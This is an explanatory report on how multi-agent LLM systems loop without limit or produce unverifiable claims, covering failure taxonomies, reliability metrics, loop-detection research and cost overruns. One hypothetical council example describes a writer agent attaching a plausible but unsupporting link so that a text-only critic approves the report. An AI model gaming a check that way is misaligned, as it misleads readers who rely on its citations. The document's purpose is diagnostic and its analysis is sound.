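# Uncontrolled iteration and unverifiable outputs in multi-agent LLM systems: why extra reasoning depth can reduce reliability

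## What is a multi-agent LLM system, and what can go wrong with its loops and its outputs?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a sequence. Most people use one as a chatbot, which replies only when they type a message. In a multi-agent LLM system, several LLM-driven programs interact mostly with one another instead of with a person. They plan the work, do parts of it, comment on one another's drafts and pass results along, and the user may see only the end product. These exchanges can continue without limit or improvement, and they can also produce text whose claims nobody can check.

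### From chatbot to agent

An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it reasons, acts, observes the result and continues. Reasoning here means only writing intermediate text, such as a plan or a note on what is still missing. Acting means issuing a request that ordinary software carries out, such as a web search, a database query or a message to another agent. The software then adds the result to the model's input, and the next pass begins. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this software scaffolding and notes that many agents use ReAct, a prompting scheme that guides the model through this cycle.

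Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the cycle as three equations. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, which starts with the task. A decision function π picks an action, aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment E returns an observation, oₜ = E(aₜ). An update function f adds both to the history, hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ). The agent's earlier actions, including its mistakes, therefore become part of its later input. Nothing in the equations ends the cycle, so someone has to add a termination rule, a condition under which the loop stops.

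People use the word "agent" in different ways. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves it for systems in which the model directs its own process, and uses "workflow" for systems in which program code sets the path in advance. Many working systems mix the two, and a workflow can also get stuck if it contains a loop.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or share work on one task. Kim and colleagues do not count a single model rereading and correcting its own answer, since everything there happens inside one loop. Four arrangements come up again and again:

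- **Chain.** Each agent works on the previous agent's output. One writes an outline, the next a draft, a third translates it.
- **Orchestrator with workers.** A central agent splits the task as it goes, hands out the pieces and merges the results. In the product that Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes, a lead agent plans, subagents search in parallel, and a separate citation agent matches claims to passages in the sources. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, describes the same division of labour in a programming tool.
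- **Writer with critic.** One agent drafts, another evaluates, and the draft goes back for revision. Microsoft's documentation for AutoGen, a framework for building such systems, calls this the reflection pattern.
- **Debate among peers.** There is no central agent. Each one answers, reads the others' answers and answers again, until they agree or a vote settles the matter.

A round is one pass in which agents read the current drafts or answers and produce new ones. A discussion is closed if the agents see only one another's text during its rounds and receive no new evidence.

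A plain chain ends when its last agent finishes. The other arrangements usually contain a feedback path, which sends an agent's output back to an agent that has already run, so steps can repeat. For example, the critic's objections go back to the writer, and the orchestrator reads the workers' findings and can order more searches. These feedback paths are the source of much of the benefit of multi-agent systems and many of their problems.

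### A planner, a writer and a critic

Suppose a town council wants a two-page report on whether lower speed limits have reduced road injuries in similar towns, with a source for every factual claim. It uses a system of three agents.

In a normal run, the planner breaks the request into questions: which towns count as similar, when each lowered its limits, and how many injuries each recorded before and after. The writer searches, opens council documents and drafts the report, saving the passage that contains each figure. The critic receives the draft with those passages and objects that one figure covers the whole county instead of the town, and that a sentence about cycling has no source. The writer corrects the figure, deletes the sentence and resubmits. The critic approves, which satisfies the termination rule, so the software delivers the report after two rounds.

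In a variant of this example, the critic's instructions tell it to approve only a "comprehensive" report, and it asks for injury counts by month, which no town publishes. The writer searches, finds nothing, and adds a paragraph on seasonal traffic. The critic objects that the paragraph lacks monthly figures. By round thirty the report is nine pages long and the objection is the same as in round three. No component has crashed, and each agent is following its instructions. The run continues because its only exit depends on what a model happens to write.

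Framework developers know about this case. The *Feedback Loop* page in the documentation for AG2, an agent framework, describes a drafter and a reviewer that alternate until the reviewer approves or they reach a maximum number of turns, which the page describes as a safety cap. With a cap of ten turns, the council's run would stop and so would the charges, but the council would still have no approved report. Anthropic mentions a related failure among the early errors of its research system, in which agents kept searching the web for sources that did not exist.

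A third run looks better than the first two. It is quick and cheap, and its report reads well. The writer reads a dozen documents, but the software then discards them to save space and keeps only the writer's notes. One note reads "injuries down about a fifth, several towns". In the draft this becomes "comparable towns saw injuries fall by around 20 per cent", with a link to the front page of one council's transport department. The critic sees only the draft, and approves it in the first round because the sentence is clear and has a link. The 20 per cent figure may be right, but a councillor who follows the link won't find it there, and can't work out which towns the sentence means, over which years, or whether "injuries" includes minor ones.

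### When repetition becomes uncontrolled

Uncontrolled iteration is repetition that has no effective limit or makes no progress. The run with the stubborn critic had both faults, but they can occur separately.

An effective bound is a limit on steps, time or money that covers the whole repeated path and that no model output can override. A limit of ten searches per draft does not bound the path from writer to critic and back, because the number of drafts is still unlimited. A rule to stop when the critic is satisfied covers the whole path, but it may never take effect because it depends on a model's output. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *When Agents Do Not Stop* to define an "infinite agentic loop" as a feedback path that has no effective stopping bound and keeps triggering costly actions or actions that make the stored state grow. They stress that a loop is not in itself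 a defect, since agents work by looping.

Lack of progress is harder to define. A round makes progress if it brings the output closer to what the task requires, for example by settling an objection or adding relevant evidence. New wording alone does not count. Hou and colleagues leave out loops whose only fault is that nothing improves, because their method inspects program code and cannot recognise such loops there. Their scope is sensible for a code scanner but too narrow for somebody who has to rely on the output, since a system with a working cap of fifty rounds can spend forty-five of them on rewording. Conversely, a loop with no bound may be making steady progress, in which case the missing bound is a risk that has not yet caused harm.

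### Unverified, unverifiable and false

An output is unverifiable if no available check can show whether it is right or wrong. Which checks are available depends on who is checking and what they have. A councillor with the writer's saved passages could test the 20 per cent claim in a few minutes. Without them, the councillor would have to choose a set of towns, collect the records and redo the study, which would be a new investigation rather than a check of the report.

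An unverified claim is one that nobody has checked yet, though somebody could. If the report gives the date on which a neighbouring town lowered its limit and links to the council's order, the claim is unverified until someone checks the date against the order. A false claim is wrong, whether or not anybody can tell. If the report gives one town's injuries as 31 and the linked table shows 41, the claim is false, but it is easy to check and a competent check will catch it. The 20 per cent claim is harder to deal with because no reader can tell whether it is true.

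More checking resolves unverified claims, though it takes time. It doesn't help with unverifiable claims, because the material needed to check them was gone before checking began. Preventing those requires changing what the system keeps and passes on. A second critic that sees only the same draft would be no better able to check them than the first.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) lists incorrect, unsupported and unverifiable content as separate kinds of fluent error. "Unsupported" refers to evidence grounding, the degree to which the supplied evidence backs each claim in an output. An unsupported claim can still be checkable. For example, if the report gives the town's population without a source, anyone can look it up. Support also does not guarantee truth, since the council document may contain an error.

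The results of some tasks are easy to check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking. Anyone with access to the database can look up whether the reservation exists. This lookup is an external check, meaning its result depends on something outside the models' own text. Research reports are harder to check. Experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive, as Anthropic points out, and the reference material keeps changing. A verifier, meaning any program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output, can therefore settle some of the claims in a report and leave others open.

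Each failure can contribute to the other. If the council's critic rejects every sentence without a link, the writer can end the loop by finding evidence or by attaching a link that looks plausible. A critic that reads only the draft will accept either, and the plausible link takes less work. A termination rule that depends only on the text can therefore end a run that would not otherwise stop, but produce a report that nobody can check.

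### Three forms of reasoning depth

Reasoning depth is the amount of sequential work a system does before giving its final answer. It comes in three forms, and "let it think more" could mean any of them.

Longer reasoning in one model call means the model writes more intermediate text before it answers. Anthropic describes its version, extended thinking, as a scratchpad where a lead agent can work out which tools fit a task and how many subagents to use. Each new line builds on the lines above it, and no outside information enters unless the model calls a tool while reasoning.

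Each extra round of revision sends the draft through the feedback loop again. The round adds a comment from another agent and, in some designs, the result of a new search. Its value therefore depends heavily on whether the critic has any information besides the draft.

Each agent added to a chain adds a handover. The next agent usually works from a message or summary and does not see everything its predecessor saw. It may catch a mistake that its predecessor could not, or it may lack the detail needed to catch any, as the council's critic did once the documents were gone.

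An example with invented numbers shows how these forms combine. Suppose the council's planner makes one model call, the writer and critic then go through four rounds, and each call uses 2,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or word fragment). That makes nine calls in sequence and 18,000 tokens. Doubling the reasoning in each call keeps the nine calls but uses 36,000 tokens. Doubling the rounds instead gives 17 calls and 34,000 tokens, while adding a fact-checker between the writer and critic gives 13 calls and 26,000 tokens. The first two changes use nearly the same number of tokens but affect the report quite differently, so we can learn little about one from evidence about the other. Agents can also work in parallel. Five workers searching at once add breadth without lengthening the sequence.

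People add depth because it often helps. Many problems are too hard to answer in one go but can be solved in intermediate steps, and a reviewer can catch a slip that the author missed. In open-ended research, nobody can say beforehand how many steps the job will take, so a short fixed procedure would fail on the harder cases. Anthropic attributes the success of its multi-agent system mainly to its ability to use enough tokens on a problem, with the work spread over several context windows (a context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once). The added complexity takes time and money, and Anthropic advises developers to add it only when it demonstrably improves the outcome. It suggests that a writer paired with a critic is a good fit when drafts improve with a person's feedback and a model can give that kind of feedback.

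### Reliability and best-case ability

Reliability is the chance of a correct, completed result over repeated runs of the same task. A run fails if it hits its cap without a finished report or produces a wrong one. The definition refers to repeated runs because the same system can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next.

Best-case ability is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The usual measure is pass@k, for k attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, introduced a stricter counterpart, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If every run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

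pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

The same system can look nearly infallible or nearly useless, depending on whether its developer reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt has a 75 per cent chance of success, pass@k is about 98 per cent for three attempts, while Anthropic calculates that pass^k is about 42 per cent. For ten attempts, pass@k is almost exactly 100 per cent and pass^k is about 6 per cent.

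The formulas assume that runs are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that if the runs share some hidden condition that raises or lowers all their chances of success together, pass^k is at least pᵏ and can be well above it. Suppose a system always succeeds on three tasks out of four and always fails on the fourth. Its average success rate, pass^3 and pass@3 are all 75 per cent, because retrying a task never changes the result. *τ-bench* therefore estimates pass^k separately for each task and then averages over tasks. For each task, it does n runs and calculates what share of the possible groups of k runs contain only successes. With three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs qualify, so the estimated pass^2 is one half.

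Definitions of reliability differ. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that every repeated execution succeeds (pass^k). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates it from accuracy and divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Its score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that fails every time scores as high as one that never fails. This definition suits an engineer who wants to know how predictable a component is, but a council waiting for a usable report needs one that includes correctness.

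Both pass@k and pass^k also require a way to tell success from failure. *τ-bench* associates pass@k with work such as programming, where unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) can pick the one good attempt out of ten. If the council had ten reports on speed limits, one of them correct and none with traceable sources, it would have no way to tell which one to use. It also could not estimate the system's reliability by running it a hundred times, because it could not tell which runs had succeeded.

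## What do recorded runs show about how these systems fail?

Benchmarks give researchers a way to tell good runs from bad, which the town council lacked. Each task has a checkable result, so researchers can run a system many times, sort the runs by outcome and read what the agents wrote along the way. A trace is the full record of a run, with every message, tool call and result in order.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, collected such traces for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and derived from them a list of failure types, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Later studies have borrowed its terms. The paper's first version, from March 2025, covers about 150 traces from five software frameworks. The NeurIPS version, from later that year, covers 1,642 traces from seven. The Berkeley figures below come from the NeurIPS version unless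 the text names the first.

### How the Berkeley group read the traces

The group began without a list of expected failures. Using grounded theory, a social science method, six experts read 150 traces of programming and mathematics tasks, labelled each kind of misbehaviour, compared the labels across systems, and stopped when further traces produced no new labels. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Two of the frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester.

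Labels are only useful if different readers apply them to the same events. The group measured this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of judgements on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the first version, Cemri and colleagues describe how three annotators independently labelled the same five traces and reached only 0.24. They then rewrote definitions, merged some failure modes and split others. On five new traces they reached 0.92, and on another five 0.84. The 0.88 in the paper's abstract is the average of those two later rounds, so it rests on ten traces and on annotators who had refined the definitions themselves.

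OpenAI's language model o1 labelled all 1,642 traces, because having people read them would have cost too much. With the definitions and some worked examples in its prompt, its yes-or-no judgements matched the experts' 94 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The raw percentage makes the model look better than it is, because most failure modes are absent from most traces. If two annotators each answered "absent" nine times in ten, they would agree on 82 per cent of judgements by chance. Two other figures are more useful. The model found 77 per cent of the failures that the experts had marked, and the experts had marked 83 per cent of the failures it reported.

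### Fourteen failure modes

MAST sorts fourteen failure modes into three categories. The last column gives each mode's share of all the failures that the annotating model recorded.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The agents ignore a stated requirement | 11.8 |
| | Disobeying the role specification | One agent behaves like another | 1.5 |
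| | Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo completed steps | 15.7 |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent context drops out | 2.8 |
| | Unawareness of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise that they should stop | 12.4 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2 |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses where it could have asked | 6.8 |
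| | Task derailment | Work drifts away from the task | 7.4 |
| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something others need | 0.85 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | Advice or a correction has no effect | 1.9 |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent does something other than what it reasoned | 13.2 |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is done | 6.2 |
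| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2 |
| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but gets it wrong | 9.1 |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of recorded failures rather than of runs. Step repetition accounts for 15.7 per cent of the failures, but the percentage of runs that repeat a step could be much higher. Step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions, the two modes closest to uncontrolled iteration, together account for 28.1 per cent of the failures. Missing and incorrect verification account for 17.3 per cent.

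The MAST percentages differ between versions. In the March 2025 version, system design accounted for 37.2 per cent of failures and verification for 31.4 per cent. In the current version, the figures are 44.2 and 23.5 per cent. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.77 per cent for design, 36.94 for misalignment and 21.30 for verification, which match neither version. A MAST percentage is therefore ambiguous unless the version is cited with it.

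The shares also depend on which systems were pooled. For two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the group counted failures over 100 runs in each of two frameworks, on the same programming benchmark. With Qwen2.5-Coder, ChatDev repeated steps in 96 runs and MetaGPT in 35. ChatDev failed to recognise when to stop in 94 runs and stopped too early in one, while MetaGPT failed to recognise when to stop in 3 and stopped too early in 47. Since the model and the tasks were the same, the framework must account for most of this difference. With CodeLlama, a weaker model, both frameworks repeated steps in nearly every run. MAST can describe such a pattern of failures once the runs exist, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that a developer cannot tell from a system's design alone which of the fourteen modes it is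 likely to show.

Two ChatDev runs from the first version illustrate the labels. In one, a programmer agent working on a word-guessing game went through seven cycles of discussion with other agents without updating its initial code. The finished game contained five words. In the other, the agents wrote a chess program that was unplayable. The verifying agent had checked that the code compiled but had not run it or compared it with the rules of chess.

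Cemri and colleagues trace many failures to poor instructions, design or communication before the verification stage. They regard verification as the last line of defence and don't blame it for every failure, even though a perfect verifier would have caught all those in the table. Systems with explicit verifiers generally had fewer failures, but many of those verifiers made only superficial checks even when prompted to be thorough.

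### Attempts at repair

The group then tried to fix two of the systems. ChatDev originally solved 25.0 per cent of 32 small programming tasks, such as a chess game or a body-mass calculator. In some runs a junior agent had closed a discussion before the agents had settled the requirements, so the group changed the prompts to give the senior agent the final word. It also instructed the reviewer to look for edge cases. With the new prompts, ChatDev solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks. In another fix, the group replaced ChatDev's fixed sequence of work with a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews, or after a maximum number of iterations. This version solved 40.6 per cent.

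The text of the first version gives the best gain as 14 per cent, but its results table shows a rise from 25.0 to 40.6 per cent. That is 15.6 percentage points, the figure in the NeurIPS version, or five more working programs on 32 tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the same repair raised ChatDev's score only from 89.6 to 91.5 per cent. Still, the better of the two repairs gave ChatDev an extra feedback path with a cap and a stricter exit condition, so more repetition can help if it has a purpose and a limit.

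Two changes to AG2 had mixed results on 200 mathematics exercises, each repeated six times. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a verification section raised accuracy from 84.75 to 89.75 per cent. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier, with only the verifier able to end the conversation, raised it to 85.50 per cent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. With GPT-4o, each change added between four and five percentage points.

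Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models will not be enough to remove the failures in MAST. They compare multi-agent systems to human organisations, in which capable people can fail together if the structure is bad. Their repairs show that design matters when the model stays the same, but not what a much better model would do inside the old design, which is what the conjecture is about. The failure rates in the study, from 41 to 86.7 per cent depending on the system and benchmark, come mostly from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and are out of date by late 2026.

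### Repetition in runs that succeed

In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to three newer models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. The paper mainly proposes a method that uses a dependency graph to guide the search for faults, but an appendix examines how ordinary agents fail. The tasks come from ITBench, a benchmark in which an agent must work out from alerts, logs and measurements why a computer service broke down. Each run used a single agent in a ReAct loop, so the results provide evidence about looping and checking but very little about coordination between agents.

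Step repetition was the most common failure for all three models, but it did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71 per cent of its successful runs and 59 per cent of its failed ones. Incorrect verification was much more common in failed runs. It occurred in 66 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14 per cent of its successful ones, compared with 83 and 43 per cent for Kimi K2, and 94 and 50 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B.

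At the rates above, incorrect verification is a better warning of failure than repetition. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash makes 100 runs and 75 succeed. About 53 of the successes and 15 of the failures would contain repetition. A run with repetition then has a 22 per cent chance of being a failure, compared with 32 per cent for a run without it, so an operator who stopped every run that repeated a step would mostly stop runs that were going to succeed. For incorrect verification, the chance of failure is about 61 per cent with the label and 12 per cent without it.

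The assumed success rate is realistic. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) analysed 310 ITBench traces from the same three models. Gemini 3 Flash had an average recall (the share of true causes that the agent found) of 75.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B had only 12.4 per cent, so the figures for its successful runs rest on very few cases.

Repetition does little harm. Sebin and colleagues found it in over 90 per cent of Kimi K2's successful runs and suggest that it is part of the job, since an engineer also queries the same measurement again to see whether a service is recovering. They even suspect that Gemini 3 Flash sometimes fails because it doesn't iterate enough. The findings of Jha and colleagues support a different explanation, that much of the repetition was probably waste that didn't stop the agents from succeeding. Most of the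 repeated tool calls they examined were retries of failed calls, and they found no evidence of productive re-analysis. Their agents also worked from a stored snapshot of each incident, so no service could recover between two queries.

The Berkeley data support the ITBench result on repetition but not the one on verification. Step repetition appeared in 20 per cent of ChatDev's successful runs and 20 per cent of its failed ones, and in 16.7 and 22.2 per cent of MetaGPT's. Incorrect verification was only slightly more common in ChatDev's failed runs than in its successful ones (25 against 20 per cent), and Cemri and colleagues class it as non-fatal. They class unawareness of termination conditions as fatal because it occurred in no successful run and in 10 or 11 per cent of failed ones. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30 runs per framework, in which 10 per cent of ChatDev's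 failures would be two runs. The ITBench result on verification is based on more data, but part of the link between incorrect verification and failure is true by definition, because when an agent checks a wrong answer and approves it, the check is incorrect and the run fails.

The finding on repetition is also limited because the labels in *MAD*, the published Berkeley dataset, are binary. An agent that repeats a search once gets the same label as one that repeats it forty times. The studies show that the presence of repetition predicts failure poorly, but not whether a long run of identical steps predicts it better.

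Jha and colleagues also give overall shares for the fourteen modes. These are not a replication of MAST, because they match the Berkeley shares to within rounding on every mode and include 1.9 per cent for ignoring another agent's input, which a lone agent cannot do.

The ITBench runs offer some evidence on the conjecture about better models. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24 per cent of traces, Kimi K2 in 7 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The average failed run contained 5.3 different failure modes for GPT-OSS-120B, 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 2.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. A better model can therefore eliminate some of MAST's failure modes without a change in design, but incorrect verification still occurred in two thirds of the failed runs of the strongest model tested.

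### Stopping too late, stopping too early, and going round in circles

MAST classifies step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions under system design, but premature termination under verification. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) places all three in one category, control flow, and defines them more precisely. A termination miss occurs when the agent continues after completing the task, a premature termination when it stops before completing it, and a step loop when it repeats earlier steps without justification, whether or not the task is complete.

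The council's report could fail in any of these ways. The critic that keeps asking for monthly injury counts causes a step loop. If the agents finished the report in round two but kept polishing it until round ten, that would be a termination miss. If the planner delivered the first draft with half the towns missing, that would be premature termination. The fix depends on the failure, because a rule that makes agents stop sooner reduces needless polishing but makes an incomplete report more likely. In the Qwen2.5-Coder runs, ChatDev nearly always failed to recognise when the task was finished, while MetaGPT often stopped too early.

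In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified what goes wrong inside a discussion, which none of these categories describes. They had groups of open-weight models debate 7,300 tasks, from medical exam questions to coding and ethics. The groups failed 3,543 of them, and the taxonomy is based on the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round. Language models proposed and assigned most of the labels. To test the taxonomy, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, at first without seeing it, and 93.4 per cent of the errors they described fitted one of its detailed labels.

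Recovery failures, in which agents miss a chance to repair an error, appeared in 94.9 per cent of the failed debates. Consensus failures, such as agreeing before anyone has checked the evidence, appeared in 83.4 per cent. These percentages mean little without a comparison, because a debate that ends wrongly has almost by definition failed to recover. Pitre and colleagues therefore also had a model label 500 successful debates without access to the outcome. The model labelled at least one error in 91.2 per cent of them.

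Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 per cent, and errors in using tools or evidence were almost equally common in both. The debates differed in what happened after these errors. Premature consensus occurred in 20 per cent of successful debates and 71 per cent of failed ones. Persistent wrong framing, in which the agents stick to a misreading of the problem, occurred in 8 per cent of successful debates and 60 per cent of failed ones. Individual mistakes were the main problem in the first round. Consensus errors rose in the second, when agents first saw one another's answers, and failures to recover from errors became more common later. When most agents started with a wrong answer, the group ended with the right one only about a third of the time.

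This fits the ITBench result. In both studies, the ordinary errors and repeated steps common in traces are weak predictors of how a run will end. Incorrect checks that the agent accepts and wrong agreements that the group doesn't revisit are better signs that a run will fail.

### What a trace cannot show

A trace records the order of events, which is weak evidence of cause. For example, after reaching a premature consensus, agents in the debates ignored a tool result 2.8 times as often as agents at the same stage of debates without a premature consensus. Early agreement may have made them careless, or a hard question may have caused both errors. Pitre and colleagues say that such patterns do not establish causality. Language models are also poor at identifying the decisive error. The best model that Bi and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1, attributed failures correctly 18.15 per cent of the time.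 Bi and colleagues knew the correct answers because they had created the failures by inserting errors into successful runs. That is a good way to test a diagnostic tool, but the resulting dataset can't be used to estimate how often each failure occurs naturally.

To establish a cause, researchers have to change one thing and run the system again. Pitre and colleagues did this for some design choices, using the same questions each time. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent, while increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. Determining whether a multi-agent system fails because it has several agents requires controlled comparisons with single agents, not just a collection of multi-agent traces.

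We also cannot infer from the shares in these studies how often deployed systems fail. Researchers chose the tasks, and the Berkeley group deliberately made one of its programming sets easy so that it could isolate the failures it wanted to study. It also had to leave out closed commercial products such as Manus, which may not give access to full traces. The debates of Pitre and colleagues do not cover long jobs in which agents work mainly through files, tools and memory. Finally, a missing limit does not show up in the traces if no recorded run needed it, so researchers have to inspect the program code to find it.

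Errors are hardest to count when the annotator misses them too. As an annotator, o1 missed nearly a quarter of the failures that human experts identified, and nobody knows how many the experts missed. An annotating model may share the weaknesses of the models it is judging. In the council's third run, nothing repeats and the run stops on time, so an annotator that accepted the untraceable 20 per cent figure, as the critic did, would record no failure. Benchmarks also need results that somebody can check, so these studies can count wrong outputs but contain few that nobody could have checked.

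## How does an agent loop end up without a limit, and what does it cost?

Hou and colleagues searched program code for infinite agentic loops, their term for costly feedback paths with no effective bound. "Infinite" means that the code permits the loop to repeat forever, but the program may still end normally on almost every run, so its developer may never notice the fault.

### A loop that only the model can end

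One of their cases comes from Bisheng, an open-source platform for LLM applications. A function there sends requests to a model from the company Moonshot and lets the model ask for web searches before it answers. It works like this:

1. The function sends the message history to the model.
2. The model returns a reply with a finish reason, a short code for why it stopped writing. The code "tool_calls" means that it wants to use a tool.
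3. If that tool is web search, the function adds the model's request and a tool message to the history.
4. If the finish reason was "tool_calls", the function goes back to step 1 with the longer history. Otherwise it returns the reply.

The loop ends only when the model's output contains no tool calls. It has no timeout and no cap on tool calls, so as long as each output contains a tool call, the function keeps calling the model, and every call sends more text than the last.

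The function also contains a "break" statement, but it ends only the inner loop, which goes through the tools requested in a single reply. A reviewer could easily mistake it for a safeguard. If a reply requests a tool other than web search, the break ends the inner loop, but the finish reason is still "tool_calls", so the outer loop calls the model again. The function has added nothing to the history, so the model gets exactly the same input as before.

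Other cases look like ordinary error handling. In the LiteRAG project, a planner keeps asking the model for a plan until the software can parse the reply. When a sample assistant from NVIDIA gets an empty reply, it adds a message demanding a real output and tries again. Retrying makes sense when the error is temporary, but if the model can't produce the required format at all, every retry will fail.

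### Limits in the wrong place

Popular frameworks offer limits, such as a maximum number of iterations in LangChain and a maximum number of turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK. But developers can leave these limits out, switch them off or attach them to the wrong part of the program.

With a cap of ten searches per draft, for example, the council's writer could still make 500 searches over 50 rejected drafts. Capping the drafts as well would limit the total, but nested caps multiply. With at most 20 drafts, ten model calls per draft and three attempts at each call, the system can make 600 calls, far more than any single cap the developer set.

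An exit condition can also depend on something the program doesn't control. Hou and colleagues distinguish loops by what determines whether they continue: a fixed rule, the model's output, a tool's result, the state of an outside service, or an error. A loop that waits for a website to recover has a clear exit condition, but it will run as long as the website is down.

### How to find a missing bound without running the program

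Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a static analyser, which examines code without running it. Searching for the usual loop commands would miss many cases, because agent frameworks often handle the repetition themselves. In LangGraph, for instance, a developer can declare that the tool step leads back to the model step, and the framework runs the resulting loop.

IAL-Scan first translates programs written with eight frameworks into a common description that lists their model calls, tool calls, state changes, exits and limits. From this it builds a graph of which steps can follow which, including transitions that exist only inside a framework. It then looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of steps where every step can lead to every other. It ignores exits at this stage because an exit may stop a repetition but does not show whether repetition is possible.

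The analyser keeps a group only if the program can reach it and it contains either a costly action, such as a model call, or an action that makes the stored state grow. It then finds the condition that controls the repetition and checks whether any limit applies to that condition or to the whole path around it. Neither a turn cap on a nested agent nor an exit that depends on the model's output counts as a limit on the outer path. Finally, GPT-5.5 reads the relevant code and discards likely false alarms.

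IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops in 6,549 Python repositories, which GPT-5.5 cut to 74 alerts. Two of the researchers reviewed the alerts independently and, after discussing their disagreements, confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six loops had effective limits that the analyser had trouble recognising, such as those in a framework's default settings.

| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Share (%) |
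|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejection | 17 | 25.0 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 23.5 |
| Conversation between agents with no turn limit | 14 | 20.6 |
| Workflow that leads back to an earlier step | 9 | 13.2 |
| Messages that re-enter the system | 7 | 10.3 |
| Feedback from delegation, an evaluator or a nested run | 5 | 7.4 |

Hou and colleagues also list root causes, and one failure can have several. All 68 failures lacked a strong bound, by definition. Tool results controlled the retries in 28 cases, the model's output controlled termination in 26, and 23 had no exit. In 19 cases, the growing state made each pass more expensive.

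The 47 projects are 0.7 per cent of the repositories, which probably underestimates how many projects have the fault. The researchers checked for missed cases with two other LLM-based tools, which found seven more failures even though they were run only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate. GPT-5.5 may also have rejected real failures, since in two repeat runs it kept only 64 and 60 of the 68. The figure also excludes every loop that has a working cap but makes no progress.

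However, "confirmed" means only that two people read the code and found no effective bound, not that anyone saw the program run without stopping. The 0.7 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how often loops get stuck in practice. To learn that, we need reports from people who ran such programs.

### Overruns that people paid for

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects reports of unexpected spending from popular agent projects on GitHub. Each project had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a cost or token limit or had a complaint about overspending. Searching their public issues for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop" helped produce 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110. In 63 of these, from 2023 to 2026, a user described an actual overrun. The other 47 are mostly feature requests and admissions by developers that their framework has no working spending limit.

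A second rater, who had not seen the original labels, mostly agreed with them on whether a report described a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a developer's statement or a feature request (Cohen's kappa 0.84). However, these labels don't exactly match the split between the 63 incidents and the rest, so the agreement does not directly support the count of 63. The raters agreed much less on what had caused each overrun (kappa 0.44). According to one passage of the paper, nobody re-rated the causes, which contradicts the passages that report this figure.

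The counts by cause are therefore rough. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 reports. Another 22 concern costs that were hidden from users or shown incorrectly, 13 concern histories that grew too large, and 11 concern work that an agent delegated to others. Many of these overruns would have happened even without an infinite loop, because a run that eventually stops can still be too expensive.

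The largest documented loss is about $2,150, from one user, and it accounts for most of the catalogue's total. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in compaction, which condenses a long history to make room for new text. In another project, a component meant only to observe an agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single call. Dollar losses of this size are unpleasant for an individual but small for a company. Companies may have had larger losses, since they have little reason to describe them in public.

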